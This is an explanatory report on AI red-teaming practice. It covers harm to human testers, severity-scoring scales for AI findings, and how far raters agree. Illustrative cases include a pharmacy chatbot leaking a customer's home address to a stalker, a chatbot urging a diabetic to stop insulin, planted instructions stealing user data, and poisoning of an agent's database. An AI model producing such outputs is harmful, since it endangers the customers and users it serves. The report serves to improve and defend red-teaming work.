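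One of the Korean testers felt ashamed even though none of his attacks succeeded. He had drawn on his own experience of discrimination to try to get the model to call people like him inferior. Another felt guilty about inventing experiences of prejudice to make her prompts work. Others found reading the model's replies worse than writing the prompts. One said it felt as if "the whole world is speaking to me", since the model had learned from society at large.

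Pendse and colleagues also cite evidence from other fields. Some actors have had nightmares about their characters' traumas or confused a character's thoughts with their own. In a virtual-reality version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, people who gave electric shocks to a virtual learner showed physical signs of stress, although they knew she wasn't real. The response was weaker but still present when she communicated only by text. The text-only version is fairly close to typing at a chatbot, but most red-teamers ask a machine for words and don't have to imagine hurting it.

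Testers should be able to consent separately to reading harmful content and to writing it. A tester may be willing to judge hate speech but not to write it, and blurring the model's replies won't help someone who is upset by her own prompts.

Workload can also make testers ill. Kommersant's *Сотрудники ИИ-компаний жалуются на стресс из-за психологического давления* relays a Financial Times report, based on unnamed sources, that several staff at the UK's AI Security Institute took sick leave because of stress. The reported causes were tight schedules for testing unreleased models and fear of what the technology might do. The remedy for an excessive workload is more staff or a later deadline.

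### What have researchers measured in red-teamers?

Testers can be told very little so far about how the work affects them. *The Human Factor in AI Red Teaming* (Zhang, Milton and colleagues, 2024) proposes a one-day workshop and has no study participants or results. The workshop's organisers, who included staff from Microsoft and OpenAI, wrote that few researchers, if any, had investigated red teaming itself, and that non-disclosure agreements often hid the practice.

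Pendse and colleagues didn't study red-teamers directly either. They compared red teaming with the work of actors, therapists, war photographers and moderators, and relied on earlier reports for its effects. Those reports mention guilt, nightmares, intrusive thoughts and symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). Much of this seems to come from *AURA* (2024), in which Zhang, Amores and colleagues surveyed 67 people who moderate, label or test content and interviewed 22 in the summer of 2023. Only nine of those surveyed and seven of those interviewed did any red teaming. But Pendse and colleagues also report that the crowdworkers in Anthropic's 2022 study felt positive about their tasks.

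Kim and colleagues measured 20 red-teamers before and after a session. All had studied at universities outside Seoul, whose graduates many Koreans regard as inferior, and they spent 45 minutes trying to get chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini to express that prejudice. The effect size in the table is the average change divided by the standard deviation of the individual changes. Researchers usually call 0.8 or more a large effect.

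| Measure | Change after the session | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| Distress at that moment | Rose | 1.08 |
| Negative feelings | Rose | 1.00 |
| Awareness of stigma against their group | Rose | 0.71 |
| Collective self-esteem (how they, and in their view others, value the group) | Fell | 0.47 |
| Positive feelings | No significant change | |
| Personal self-esteem | No significant change | |

Five of the 20 participants reacted badly enough for the researchers to recommend follow-up support. One felt their heart pounding and began to accept the model's insults without arguing. But 14 said that 45 minutes was too short, and most were keen to take part again. Several felt proud of their successful attacks even when the model's replies hurt them.

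The rise in distress is hard to dismiss, but its cause and duration are uncertain. The study had no comparison group, so some of the distress may have come from doing a difficult task under observation; participants rated their effort at 8.4 out of 10. Nobody followed them up, so the distress might have lasted an hour or a month. The fall in collective self-esteem only just reached statistical significance, and could easily be chance in a study that tested so many measures. The sample was also unusual, because Kim and colleagues recruited people whom the stereotype had already upset but turned away seven applicants who showed signs of trauma such as disturbed sleep.

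The more alarming claims come mainly from research on content moderators, which has found insomnia, depression and PTSD among them. In a survey of 188 moderators that Pendse and colleagues cite, those who more often saw distressing material had more lasting distress. It is reasonable to expect some of the same effects in red-teamers, but not at the same rates. A moderator may have to screen thousands of images or videos a day, while the Korean testers made about four attacks each. Unlike moderators, though, red-teamers have to create the material they see.

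An honest briefing would tell testers that short sessions have upset some people, that nobody knows how long the distress lasts, and that people who review similar material full time sometimes become seriously ill.

### Which protective measures work?

Nobody can yet say which measures protect red-teamers. Kim and colleagues combined a time limit, monitoring by researchers with training in counselling psychology, a breathing exercise and a debriefing, but didn't test them separately. Participants filled in the second questionnaire before the breathing exercise and the debriefing, so their scores don't measure the effect of either. The evidence for most other measures comes from different jobs.

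The link between exposure and distress in moderators is a good reason to limit testers' hours, though it doesn't show what the limit should be. Distress rose within 45 minutes in the Korean study, so even a session of that length hasn't been shown to be safe. The organiser should set the limit in advance, since most testers in that study would have carried on. The case for rotation comes from social work, where researchers recommend varied caseloads to prevent a kind of emotional exhaustion. The rota should include harmless assignments, such as checking whether the chatbot gives the right opening hours, because moving from hate speech to self-harm content gives a tester little rest.

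**Altered images.** According to Kim and colleagues, research on image moderation has found that greyscale can reduce the burden on viewers without impairing their judgement, while heavy blurring can make risks harder to assess. A sensible default is a small, grey, silent version that the tester can enlarge or restore if she needs to. Text descriptions probably suit the people who sort and assign findings, who often don't need to see the picture, but they may leave out the detail that makes an image harmful. They also protect the tester less, because she wrote the prompt and can imagine the result. Zhang and colleagues point out that most research on such tools concerns images and video, so it offers little to someone who reads text all day.

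**Preparation.** Some of the Korean testers took the model's confident insults as proof of what everyone secretly thinks. Kim and colleagues suggest teaching testers beforehand how models come to produce biased text, and reminding them during the session. They also suggest counting safe replies as achievements, so that testers don't have to hope for replies that hurt them. This would take almost no extra effort. Neither idea has been tested with red-teamers, but both would give the developer better data, since a record of good answers shows what to preserve.

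Actors use debriefs to talk about how a part affected them, and "de-roling" to separate themselves from the character. Pendse and colleagues propose that red-teamers do the same, for example by using a separate computer profile for attacks and closing it at the end of the day. They cite a study in which moderators who talked to colleagues were less distressed. That may be because people who are coping well are more sociable, but an hour of paid conversation costs little, so it is worth offering without stronger evidence. Testers should talk about how the work felt and leave out dangerous details.

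The same study linked lower distress to having mental health services available, but not to using them. The people who seek counselling are often those in most distress, so this doesn't show that counselling fails. Many moderators avoided it because they feared traumatising the counsellors or thought the counsellors would report to their employer. The service should therefore be independent and confidential, with staff who have heard such material before.

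Once a tester has found a successful attack, a script can repeat it 50 times to see how often it works, and software can sort the replies so that she reads only a few. *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming (2025)* argues for using automation to support testers, protecting their well-being and keeping their judgement in the process. But automation can also make the remaining work worse. *Locating Risk (2025)* observes that when machines take over the routine tasks in data labelling, people are left with more of the complex and sensitive ones. If software removes the harmless 90% of replies and a tester still reads as many replies a day as before, she sees ten times as many harmful ones. The organiser should therefore cap the number of disturbing replies each person reads, as well as their hours.

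### Contractors, crowdworkers and volunteers

Employees may have health insurance, sick pay and a manager who notices if they go quiet, but contractors often have none of these. Pendse and colleagues retell the story of a contract moderator who had to ask full-time colleagues for money to see her psychiatrist. Crowdworkers usually work alone, and the platform may give them little warning. Qian and colleagues report that Prolific lets people who post studies mark them as sensitive and add keywords, while Amazon Mechanical Turk offers an "adult content" qualification that restricts a task to adults. Workers wouldn't know from that label whether to expect nudity or suicide.

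Research has also paid less attention to these workers. More than three-quarters of the people Zhang and colleagues surveyed were full-time employees, and everyone in the study had some form of employment or contract. The results may therefore miss the people with the least support.

An organiser who uses outsiders should pay for their support directly, since they may have no employer to do it. Contracts should cover the cost of breaks, debriefs and counselling, including counselling after the contract ends. Kim and colleagues gave participants contact details for free counselling for one week, but they also warn that reactions can appear later, so a week may be too short. At a public event, a quiet room and a trained person on duty are more realistic than a course of therapy.

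The confidentiality agreement should state that testers may discuss the effects of the work with a doctor, a counsellor or other testers, as long as they keep their attack methods secret. Pendse and colleagues think many agreements may already allow this, but a worried contractor is unlikely to risk it. They also suggest a professional body like the American actors' union, which could bargain for debriefing time and help contractors get health insurance.

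### Should testers work on harms aimed at their own group?

People who have lived with a prejudice know how it is expressed, so they can come up with test scenes that an outsider might never think of. One Korean participant, a private tutor, had heard that parents in one area usually wanted only tutors from prestigious universities. He asked the model to play such a parent gossiping after an interview, and it added insults he hadn't suggested about the tutor's shabby looks. People in a targeted group also tend to rate the same conversation as more harmful than outsiders do.

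If an organiser assigns every test of racism to black testers and every test of misogyny to women, those testers will repeatedly have to elicit insults against themselves while their colleagues get milder work. Kim and colleagues' Korean results suggest that even one session can make people more conscious of stigma. The study had no comparison group from outside the targeted group, so it could not measure how much better members are at the work or how much more it hurts them. The participants also judged for themselves whether their attacks had succeeded.

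The organiser should invite affected people to take part as paid experts rather than exclude them for their own protection. Many of the Korean participants valued the chance to protect others like them, and without affected people, outsiders would decide what counts as an insult. The organiser should never assume that they will agree, and should offer them other assignments on the same terms. They can contribute most by designing scenarios and judging difficult replies, while scripts and other willing testers do the repetitive attacks. The pharmacy could pay survivors of domestic abuse to advise on what a controlling former partner would try, without asking any of them to write his messages.

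## How does a severity rubric let findings arrive already scored?

Testers who have the severity rubric from the start can rate each finding as they submit it. The receiving team still has to triage the findings, which means checking, ranking and assigning them. But it can sort them by severity immediately, and the reviewer only has to check each rating rather than assign it.

Suppose a two-week exercise produces 400 findings and a reviewer needs five minutes to understand each one. Without ratings, she would have to read for more than 33 hours to be sure she had seen the worst. If testers have rated each finding, she can read the 20 they marked as most serious in under two hours. Some ratings will be wrong, so she should also read a random sample of the lowest-rated findings.

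Just after an attack, the tester also remembers details that a reviewer would find hard to reconstruct. She may remember, for example, that the chatbot refused four times, that the fifth wording was an ordinary question, and that she needed no special knowledge to think of it. A reviewer could find most of this in the log, but only by reading all of it.

### What each report should contain

Besides the prompt, output and category, Ahmad and colleagues commonly ask red-teamers for a risk level on a set scale, such as low, medium and high, and for notes on how they chose it. The notes are easy to skip, but reviewers need them to check the rating. If a tester rates a finding high and the reviewer would rate it low, the reviewer can use the notes to tell whether they disagree about what happened or about how much it matters. Checking the log can settle only the first kind of disagreement.

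A report also needs the version and the number of attempts. The table shows a complete report from the pharmacy chain's privacy test, in which a tester plays the former partner.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Prompt and output | Attached in full, because the customer is invented |
| Conversation | 0612; repeats in 0613 to 0632 |
| Version | Snapshot of 2 November; system instructions version 17; English |
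| Category | Privacy: another customer's record |
| Attempts and successes | 20 repeats, 1 success |
| Rating | Critical |
| Reason | He could go to her door. He needs only her name and birthday, and he can keep asking |

When the output is dangerous, the conversation number replaces the text, as on the stop-and-document card.

A report that an attack worked once is hard to use without knowing how often it failed. The organiser should fix the number of repeats in advance, because a tester may otherwise stop as soon as the figures look good. Testers should run each repeat in a fresh conversation and leave the original discovery out of the count. Small counts still give only a rough estimate of the true success rate. At 95% confidence, one success in 20 is compatible with a true rate between about 0.1% and 25%, and nine in 10 with a rate between about 55% and nearly 100%. The rubric should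 therefore use broad bands for reproducibility, and nobody should rank nine successes in 10 above eight in 10.

Ahmad and colleagues expect report forms to change as conversations get longer and models use other tools. An agent's harmful action may not appear in the prompt or the final reply, so the report should identify that action and record what the agent had permission to do. Ahmad and colleagues also use red-teamers' prompts as the starting point for automated tests, which is easier if every report has the same format.

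### What do existing scales measure?

An organiser might hope to borrow a scale from computer security. The best known is CVSS, which FIRST, a non-profit that supports security incident teams, describes in *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (2023). Microsoft has adapted its own severity scale to AI, first in a supplement for sorting security problems in machine learning (Marshall, Parikh and colleagues, 2019). Its *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* (2023) announced a fuller version, meant to give outside researchers and the company's engineers a common framework for discussing a flaw's impact. OWASP, a community that publishes guidance on software security, is developing a scale for AI agents called AIVSS and released version 0.8 on 19 March (Huang, *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, 2026). HackerOne gives clients of its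 red-teaming service an example scale with a price for each level.

| Scale | What raises the rating | A harmful reply that breaches no security |
|---|---|---|
| CVSS 4.0, from FIRST | Ease of attack; loss of secrecy, accuracy or service | Scores 0 |
| AI classification, from Microsoft | Access to other people's data or powers; sensitivity of the data | "Content-related issue", with no severity level |
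| AIVSS 0.8, from OWASP | A CVSS score, plus the agent's freedom to act | Depends on the agent, not on the reply |
| Example criteria, from HackerOne | Kind of flaw and its effect on other users | Fixed payment for each harm agreed in advance |

CVSS produces a number from 0 to 10, with 4.0 to 6.9 counting as medium, 7.0 to 8.9 as high and 9.0 or above as critical. An analyst rates how easy the flaw is to exploit and how much it affects confidentiality (whether secrets get out), integrity (whether someone can alter data) and availability (whether the system keeps working).

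Suppose a chatbot persuades a diabetic customer to stop taking insulin. The reply reveals no secret, alters no data and leaves the chatbot running, so on a plain reading of CVSS it scores 0. It wouldn't appear in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) either. NVD's *Vulnerability Metrics* explains that a flaw with no effect on confidentiality, integrity or availability shouldn't have a record, and warns that CVSS "is not a measure of risk".

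FIRST leaves the number of customers affected, the money lost and any threat to life for the organisation using the system to consider separately. That organisation can, however, add a safety value that raises its own score if a technical flaw that damages the system's integrity or availability could predictably cause major injuries or worse. The base score that vendors usually publish doesn't include this value. In one of OWASP's worked examples, malware feeds false data to an agent that runs a water-treatment plant and the agent shuts off a city's water supply, yet the CVSS base score is 6.9, which is medium.

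CVSS also barely accounts for faults that appear only some of the time. By design, its measure of attack complexity excludes the number of attempts an attacker needs. Another measure covers attacks that may need repeating, but it has only two levels, so an attack that works half the time and one that works once in 20 could get the same value.

CVSS is still useful for some AI findings. It was built for flaws like those CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent, which could have let an attacker take control of a computer. *Rethinking CVSS scoring systems amidst AI safety and security*, from the bug bounty company Intigriti, argues that CVSS is still the right tool for many AI security findings but that AI safety needs something specific to the customer.

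Microsoft makes the same distinction in its own table. If planted instructions let an attacker take another user's data without that user clicking anything, the flaw is rated critical. If the user has to click, it is rated important, the next level down. If the attacker can only influence what the model writes, Microsoft assesses the problem separately under its responsible-AI principles. This separation suits a security team, but a tester who finds hateful or dangerous text can't use the table to rate how serious it is.

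OWASP starts with the CVSS score and adds part of the distance to 10, depending on how much freedom the agent has. An assessor gives the agent 0, 0.5 or 1 on each of ten factors, such as whether it can act without human approval, which tools it can use and whether it remembers earlier sessions. The calculation is:

AIVSS = (CVSS + (10 − CVSS) × factors ÷ 10 × threat) × mitigation

The threat value is 0.97 by default, and the mitigation value ranges from 1 for weak protection to 0.67 for strong protection. In one example, an employee poisons the database that a public-relations agent relies on. The CVSS score is 5.8 and the factors add up to 7.5. The agent's freedom therefore adds 4.2 × 0.75 × 0.97, or about 3.1, which brings the score to 8.9.

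OWASP's written levels for each factor are worth copying because an assessor can check them. For example, an agent gets 0 for persistence if it has no memory, 0.5 if it remembers only the current session, and 1 if its memory lasts across sessions. But the formula gives odd results. Of the first eight worked examples, AIVSS rates seven as critical, compared with three under CVSS, which doesn't help a team decide what to repair first. An agent with strong protection can never score above 6.7, or medium, however bad the flaw.

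The formula also can't distinguish between harmful replies. If a chatbot's factors add up to 4 and a reply scores 0 on CVSS, the default settings give 3.9, whether the reply is a racist joke or the advice about insulin.

HackerOne avoids the problem for harmful content by setting severity before the test. The client lists outputs that testers should try to produce, called flags, and sets a fixed payment for each severity level. In HackerOne's example, the client might pay $250 for an image containing blood. Testers don't have to judge the severity of a flag, but the method works only for harms that somebody thought of in advance.

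Ratings don't carry over from one programme to another either. Getting a chatbot to reveal its hidden instructions is out of scope for Microsoft, but under HackerOne's example criteria it could be high, at $5,000, or low, at $500, depending on whether the instructions count as sensitive. A briefing should therefore include the scale itself, because even experienced testers need more than an instruction to "rate each finding from low to critical".

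### An illustrative rubric

The following rubric is an illustration, not a published standard. It rates five factors that matter for both harmful content and security flaws, and a higher level is worse on each.

| Component | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude of harm | Annoyance or brief offence | Distress or loss that a person can recover from | Lasting harm to one person | A death, or lasting harm to many |
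| Help beyond public sources | Nothing that a quick search wouldn't give | Saves about an hour | Saves days, or replaces an expert | Not available elsewhere |
| Reproducibility | Under 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 to under half | Half to under 9 in 10 | 9 in 10 or more |
| Skill needed | A specialist team | Specialist knowledge | Patience, or a trick found online | None |
| Reach | Only the person who asked | One or a few other people | Anyone the attacker chooses | Many people at once |

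The anchors have to describe things a tester can observe or reasonably work out. "Serious" means different things to a lawyer and a nurse, but with "saves about an hour" they are at least answering the same question. Two testers may still choose different levels, but they can find out why.

Magnitude is the easiest component to inflate, because a tester can imagine some chain of events that leads from almost any reply to a death. FIRST tells analysts to limit themselves to a "reasonable, final outcome" that they are confident an attacker could achieve, and the same limit works for red-team findings. The tester should also rate a planted record as if it belonged to a real person. Careful tests use planted records in place of real ones, so every privacy finding would otherwise be scored as harmless.

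The row on public sources assumes that the user wants to do harm, so it makes no sense for a worried carer who asks about a dose and gets a wrong answer. For honest users, the organiser can replace it with a row on how hard the mistake would be to notice, ranging from an obviously absurd answer to an error that a pharmacist might miss.

A high number in the skill row means that the attack needs little skill, so some testers will fill it in backwards. Calling the row "ease" on the form would help.

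### Three ways to combine the levels

Besides the home address, the pharmacy's tester has a milder finding from the same assignment. The chatbot told the supposed former partner which toiletries the invented customer buys. This would upset a real customer, but she could recover from it. It happened in 9 of 10 repeats, while the chatbot gave away the address in only 1 of 20.

The two findings differ only in magnitude and reproducibility. In both, the information is not available elsewhere (level 4), the attacker needs no skill (level 4), and he can target any customer whose name and birthday he knows (level 3).

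| Component | Toiletries | Home address |
|---|---|---|
| Magnitude of harm | 2 | 4 |
| Help beyond public sources | 4 | 4 |
| Reproducibility | 4 | 1 |
| Skill needed | 4 | 4 |
| Reach | 3 | 3 |
| Sum | 17 | 16 |
| Product | 384 | 192 |
| Magnitude first | High | Critical |

Adding the levels scores the toiletries slightly higher than the address, and multiplying them scores the toiletries twice as high. The last row uses a rule in which magnitude sets the starting band, from low for level 1 to critical for level 4. The other four levels are then added together. A total of 13 or more raises the finding by one band, if there is a higher one, and a total of 7 or less lowers it by one. The toiletries start at medium and rise to high with a total of 15. The address starts at critical and stays there with a total of 12.

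Small changes to a rule can also reverse the order. If the organiser counts magnitude twice in the sum, the address scores higher, 20 to 19.

Most people would want the address repaired first, but multiplying severity by frequency puts the toiletries first. That is a sensible way to estimate expected damage when severity is measured as an amount, but the rubric's levels only rank harms. Multiplying them treats a level 4 harm as twice as bad as a level 2 harm. In the test, the toiletries came out 18 times as often as the address, so the address would still come first if being found by a violent former partner is more than 18 times as bad as him knowing which shampoo you use.

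OWASP similarly warns that the step from 5 to 6 in its own scores isn't the same size as the step from 9 to 10. Nobody should therefore average the scores, and a team should treat two findings in the same band as equally urgent. The warning would apply equally to the ten factor levels that OWASP's formula adds together.

How much reproducibility matters also depends on the user. A carer who asks a question once has a 5% chance of meeting a fault that appears once in 20 times. If each attempt is independent and nothing blocks his account, a former partner who keeps asking has a 64% chance of getting the address within 20 attempts and a 95% chance within 60, which he could manage in an evening. A low success rate mostly delays a patient attacker, so FIRST's decision to ignore the number of attempts is more reasonable than it looks.

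If magnitude comes first, a moderate harm can never rise above high, even if it affects every customer every day, and a team with a steady supply of rare but grave findings might never get round to it. The rule also gives people more reason to inflate the magnitude. It is still the best default of the three for deciding what to look at first, because a mistaken "critical" wastes a few minutes of a reviewer's time, while a mistaken "medium" could leave a woman's address exposed for weeks. When the team schedules repairs, it can give more weight to how many people each fault affects.

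An organiser can test a rule before relying on it. To build version 4.0 of CVSS, FIRST sorted about 15 million possible combinations of values into 270 groups of similar severity, asked experts to compare examples from the groups, and used their answers to rank the groups. The score now comes from a lookup table based on that ranking, with a small adjustment within each group. The illustrative rubric has 1,024 combinations, which is too many for a pharmacy to rank, but the chief pharmacist and the data protection officer could each rank a dozen invented findings. The organiser could then check whether the rule gives the same order, and would also learn of any disagreement between the two people before the first real finding arrives.

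### Findings that bypass the score

A score decides a finding's place in the queue, but some findings should skip the queue whatever their score. Sexual material involving a child goes to the child-safety contact, and any output on the organiser's list of dangerous chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear content goes through stop-and-document. Signs of a real threat to someone also skip the queue, as does a case where an agent has reached a system outside the test.

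Completing the whole rubric would also expose testers to more dangerous or illegal content than necessary. To score reproducibility, a tester has to repeat the prompt 10 or 20 times. That is tedious for a racist joke, but for a weapon it means collecting more instructions, and for an illegal image of a child it may mean repeating the crime. To score magnitude, or how much the output adds to public sources, the tester would have to study the output and perhaps look things up. The form should therefore begin with the list of overrides, and ticking one should replace the remaining fields with a phone number.

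Giving these findings the highest possible score would leave them in the ordinary queue, where more people would open them than any other finding. In a programme that pays by severity, it would also put the largest reward on outputs that nobody should be trying to collect.

The text-only placeholder in the main tracker needs some value, or the software may sort it to the bottom as unrated. When a company announces a flaw but gives no details, NVD assumes the worst and scores it 10.0. An organiser can likewise treat restricted placeholders as the worst case for display, by pinning them to the top of the list without a number. Ordinary findings with blank fields should go back to the tester for the missing facts, because testers would soon notice if leaving a field blank raised their score.

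### Who should calculate the total?

OpenAI asks testers for an overall risk level. For most exercises, it is better for testers to report only the component levels and the facts behind them, and for the form or the receiving team to work out the overall level.

Recorded facts are easier to check than an overall rating. A reviewer can confirm from the log that the chatbot gave out the address once in 20 attempts, but she can't look up whether a finding is "critical". If the organiser later decides that the scoring rule was wrong, a script can rescore all 400 findings in seconds. If the testers had sent only an overall rating, someone would have to go back and ask them for the facts, and some will have moved on to other work.

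In security, CVSS already pairs each score with a vector string, a line of abbreviations that records the value chosen for every component. FIRST requires anyone who publishes CVSS data to give both the score and the string, so that readers can see how the score was reached. The pharmacy could store the address finding as "M4 H4 R1 S4 A3", using one letter for each row of the rubric.

A tester may also lack facts she can't easily find out, such as how many customers have an address on file or whether monitoring would have blocked the account after the tenth question. CVSS divides the scoring according to who has the information. The vendor or an outside analyst normally rates the flaw itself, and each organisation that uses the software adds what it knows about current attacks and its own set-up. In a red-teaming exercise, the receiving team can correct the level for reach, and a specialist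 can fill in the row on public sources when the tester doesn't know the field.

Money is another reason not to let testers set the total. In HackerOne's example table, a critical finding pays $7,000 and a low one pays $500, so a tester who chooses her own rating is in effect setting her own fee. She could still inflate the component levels, but she would have to misstate something the reviewer can check.

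One reasonable argument against calculating scores centrally is that the components leave things out. Suppose a chatbot is always kind to a lonely customer and, over several weeks, discourages her from ringing her sister. No single reply would get more than a 1 or 2 for magnitude, and the total would be low. A tester who had read the whole conversation might be alarmed, with good reason. A form that took only the levels would not record that judgement, which may be the most valuable thing an experienced tester has to offer.

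Calculating scores centrally can also spread a mistake further. When testers choose their own ratings, some will be too harsh and others too lenient, but a bad formula misjudges every finding of the same kind in the same direction. Testers may distrust a score they had no part in setting, particularly if it lowers their pay. HackerOne advises clients to be open about how they grade AI flaws, but a tester who knows the formula also knows which level to exaggerate. Five components take longer to fill in than one, so at a public event where people have fifty minutes, an organiser can probably expect only a single choice between three anchored levels.

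The objection about lost judgement is easy to address. Once the tester enters the levels, the form can calculate the band and show it to her. If she disagrees, she chooses another band and writes a sentence explaining why. The original band stays on the record, and a person reads every disagreement before anyone assigns the finding. For the lonely customer, the tester might change "low" to "high" and write: "I read all three weeks, and it is cutting her off from her family."

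The disagreements also help the organiser check the formula as testing continues. If testers keep raising the scores for one kind of finding, the formula probably scores that kind too low, and the organiser can change it and rescore earlier findings from the levels already recorded.

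## How far can a tester's own score be trusted?

A tester's own score is usually good enough to decide which findings to read first, but on its own it is a poor basis for paying a bounty, delaying a launch or calling one model safer than another. People often score the same finding differently, and security professionals often disagree with their own earlier ratings.

### Agreement beyond chance

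Suppose two of the pharmacy chain's reviewers each rate the same 100 findings as high or low.

| | Second rater: high | Second rater: low | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First rater: high | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| First rater: low | 10 | 70 | 80 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

They agree on 80 findings, which sounds reassuring. But two people who read nothing and each marked 20 findings as high at random would also agree most of the time. Both would pick "high" for about 4% of the findings (0.2 × 0.2) and "low" for about 64% (0.8 × 0.8), so they would agree on about 68 by luck. Cohen's kappa measures how far the raters got beyond that:

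kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) = 0.375

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. One common convention calls 0.21 to 0.40 "fair" and 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial". The reviewers' kappa is low because they agreed on only 10 of the 30 findings that at least one of them rated high. If each had rated half the findings high and they had still agreed on 80, kappa would have been 0.6. Fleiss's kappa handles more than two raters, and Krippendorff's alpha can also count small differences on a rating scale less heavily than large ones.

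Real tests have the same problem. Wan and colleagues compared eight automatic judges, which were unanimous on 928 of 1,040 replies but disagreed on 39 of the 48 that the human reader had counted as successful attacks. In *MHSafeEval* (2026), a language model scored the severity of harm in 100 counselling conversations, and two experts separately judged whether each was harmful. The model's scores matched the experts' verdicts 78% to 87% of the time, but kappa was only 0.33 to 0.39.

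### How often do people agree?

In Anthropic's 2022 study (Ganguli et al.), each crowdworker rated from 0 to 4 how successfully they had made the assistant say something bad. Three reviewers then rated 1,000 of the attacks on the same scale. Agreement among all four raters (Fleiss's kappa) was 0.32. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the scale to success or failure, and to 0.55 when they also left out the attacker's rating. The attackers' ratings therefore explain only a little of the disagreement, since the three reviewers, who had no stake in the attacks, still often differed over whether an attack had worked. The study doesn't show whether attackers rated themselves too generously.

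Those ratings measured success, not severity. Ganguli and colleagues tried asking the crowdworkers how harmful and how actionable the replies were, but saw no clear signal and didn't report the results. The choice of rater also affected the study's conclusions. Larger models were no harder to attack according to the attackers' own ratings, but an automatic harm score showed the models trained with human feedback becoming harder to attack as they grew.

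Raters agreed more in some later exercises. In *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025), 17 people rated the harm of replies on a five-point scale, with an overall alpha of 0.80. But alpha ranged from 0.53 for one model to 0.82 for another, so an organiser shouldn't assume that raters who agree about one product will agree about the next. To avoid bias, the researchers excluded everyone's ratings of replies to their own prompts, so the result doesn't measure how well testers score their own findings.

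Computer security has had standard severity scores for much longer, and people still disagree. Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, surveyed 196 people who used CVSS at work and asked each to rate four known flaws with version 3.1. For one common website flaw, 58% answered that an attack needed some action by the victim, and the rest answered that it didn't. On whether a flaw could affect other parts of a system, people split roughly 60 to 40 whichever flaw they were rating. (Version 4.0 no longer asks that question.)

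Nine months later, 59 of the participants rated two of the same flaws again. Of these 118 repeat ratings, 51 fell into a different severity band, and 68% of the participants changed at least one. The participants were inconsistent, but they hadn't become stricter or more lenient as a group, since 27 ratings went up and 24 went down. Wunder and colleagues had chosen flaws and questions that experts found troublesome, so CVSS is probably more consistent on easier cases. Most participants still found CVSS useful.

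### Can a language model do the scoring?

A language model can rate thousands of findings overnight, and on clear questions it can agree with people about as well as people agree with each other. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), six people and a language model judged whether replies broke a specific written rule. Agreement (kappa) was 0.71 between the model and the people, and 0.76 between pairs of people. But answering a yes-or-no question is easier than choosing among four levels of harm.

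Models also differ in how strictly they rate. *Rating the Raters* (2026) compared human and language-model ratings of 5,990 comments and found that the two groups ranked the comments in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.92. Across 34 models, however, strictness was correlated with general capability. If a team upgrades its automatic rater halfway through an exercise, severity scores may therefore change even though the product hasn't.

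A rater that is equally accurate on two products can make one look worse than the other when both fail equally often. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two systems each fail half the time and an automatic judge classifies 80% of each system's replies correctly, but the measured failure rates are 46% for one and 60% for the other. Out of 100 replies from the first system, the judge catches 38 of the 50 harmful ones and wrongly flags 8 of the 50 safe ones. For the second, it catches 45 and wrongly flags 15. An organiser who relies on an automatic rater should therefore check it against human ratings for each product separately.

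### Vague rules, missing expertise and different values

When raters disagree, the organiser should find out why before changing the rubric, because a clearer rule won't help raters who lack expertise, and training won't resolve a difference in values.

Two people rated each conversation in Google DeepMind's STAR project, and their agreement (alpha) was 0.50. Weidinger and colleagues read the raters' explanations and found that some disagreements came from vague instructions. For example, raters differed on whether a story containing a stereotype "promotes" it, and on whether the chatbot was at fault if the tester had tricked it. The organiser can settle both questions with a sentence in the rubric.

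Raters sometimes rank findings in the same order but set different thresholds for success. In *Anecdoctoring* (2025), two people and an automatic judge rated attacks in each country. Agreement (kappa) was 0.96 for the American sample but 0.65 for the Indian one, because one person was much more reluctant to call an attack successful. Lowering the threshold for success from 4 to 3 raised the Indian figure to 0.985.

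**Missing expertise.** Wan and colleagues noticed that a rater who can program can tell whether code would work, but may accept an invented fact about an unfamiliar country as plausible. Adding more raters doesn't help if they all lack the same knowledge. When Wunder and colleagues asked what CVSS means by "availability", 112 of the 196 participants gave the same wrong answer and 74 gave the right one. Even so, most practitioners interviewed for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) reported no specific criteria for choosing raters.

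Raters may score conversations differently because their values differ. Weidinger and colleagues normally had members of the targeted group rate conversations about race and gender, but they also collected some ratings from outsiders. Members judged that the chatbot had broken the rule in 45% of cases, and outsiders in 39%. The gap came mainly from hate speech, where the rates were 50% for members and 41% for outsiders. For stereotypes they were 44% and 41%, a difference that could easily be chance. The paper's text gives the outsiders' overall rate as 30% rather than 39%, so the true size of the gap is uncertain.

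Raters who belonged to the group more often flagged indirect references and "positive" stereotypes, while outside raters more often flagged replies that failed to challenge a user's prejudice. Outside raters were also more likely to mention a disclaimer when they let a reply pass. Whether the testers belonged to the group made no significant difference to how often attacks succeeded.

Weidinger and colleagues argue that people should have priority in judging offence against their own group. Their data can't show that members' ratings are more accurate, because there is no independent right answer to compare them with. Reviewers still have to apply someone's values in close cases, and the organiser should choose whose before testing starts. Otherwise the decision will depend on which reviewer opens the finding.

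### What money does to a score

None of the human raters in the Anthropic, STAR and CVSS studies earned more for a higher score. Raters would therefore disagree even without a financial interest, but having one can push their scores consistently in one direction.

A bounty that rises with severity, as in HackerOne's example prices, can influence a tester's score even if she doesn't lie. Most ratings involve some doubt, such as whether a harm would last or whether an attacker would need special skill. If she settles every doubt in favour of the higher level, she can defend each choice and still end up with an inflated score.

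A developer that rescores its own flaws has the opposite incentive. A lower score saves it money, may keep the launch on schedule, and leaves fewer critical findings to disclose. The developer can also settle every doubt in its own favour, and it usually decides the final score. Neither effect seems to have been measured in AI red-teaming, so this argument rests on incentives.

The organiser can reduce both pressures by basing payment on the reviewed score and hiding the amount from the reviewer. The reviewer should not report to whoever controls the bounty budget. Ahmad and colleagues value outside red-teamers partly because independence reduces real or perceived conflicts of interest. That benefit is smaller if the developer can change the outsiders' scores without explaining why.

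### How to make scores more reliable

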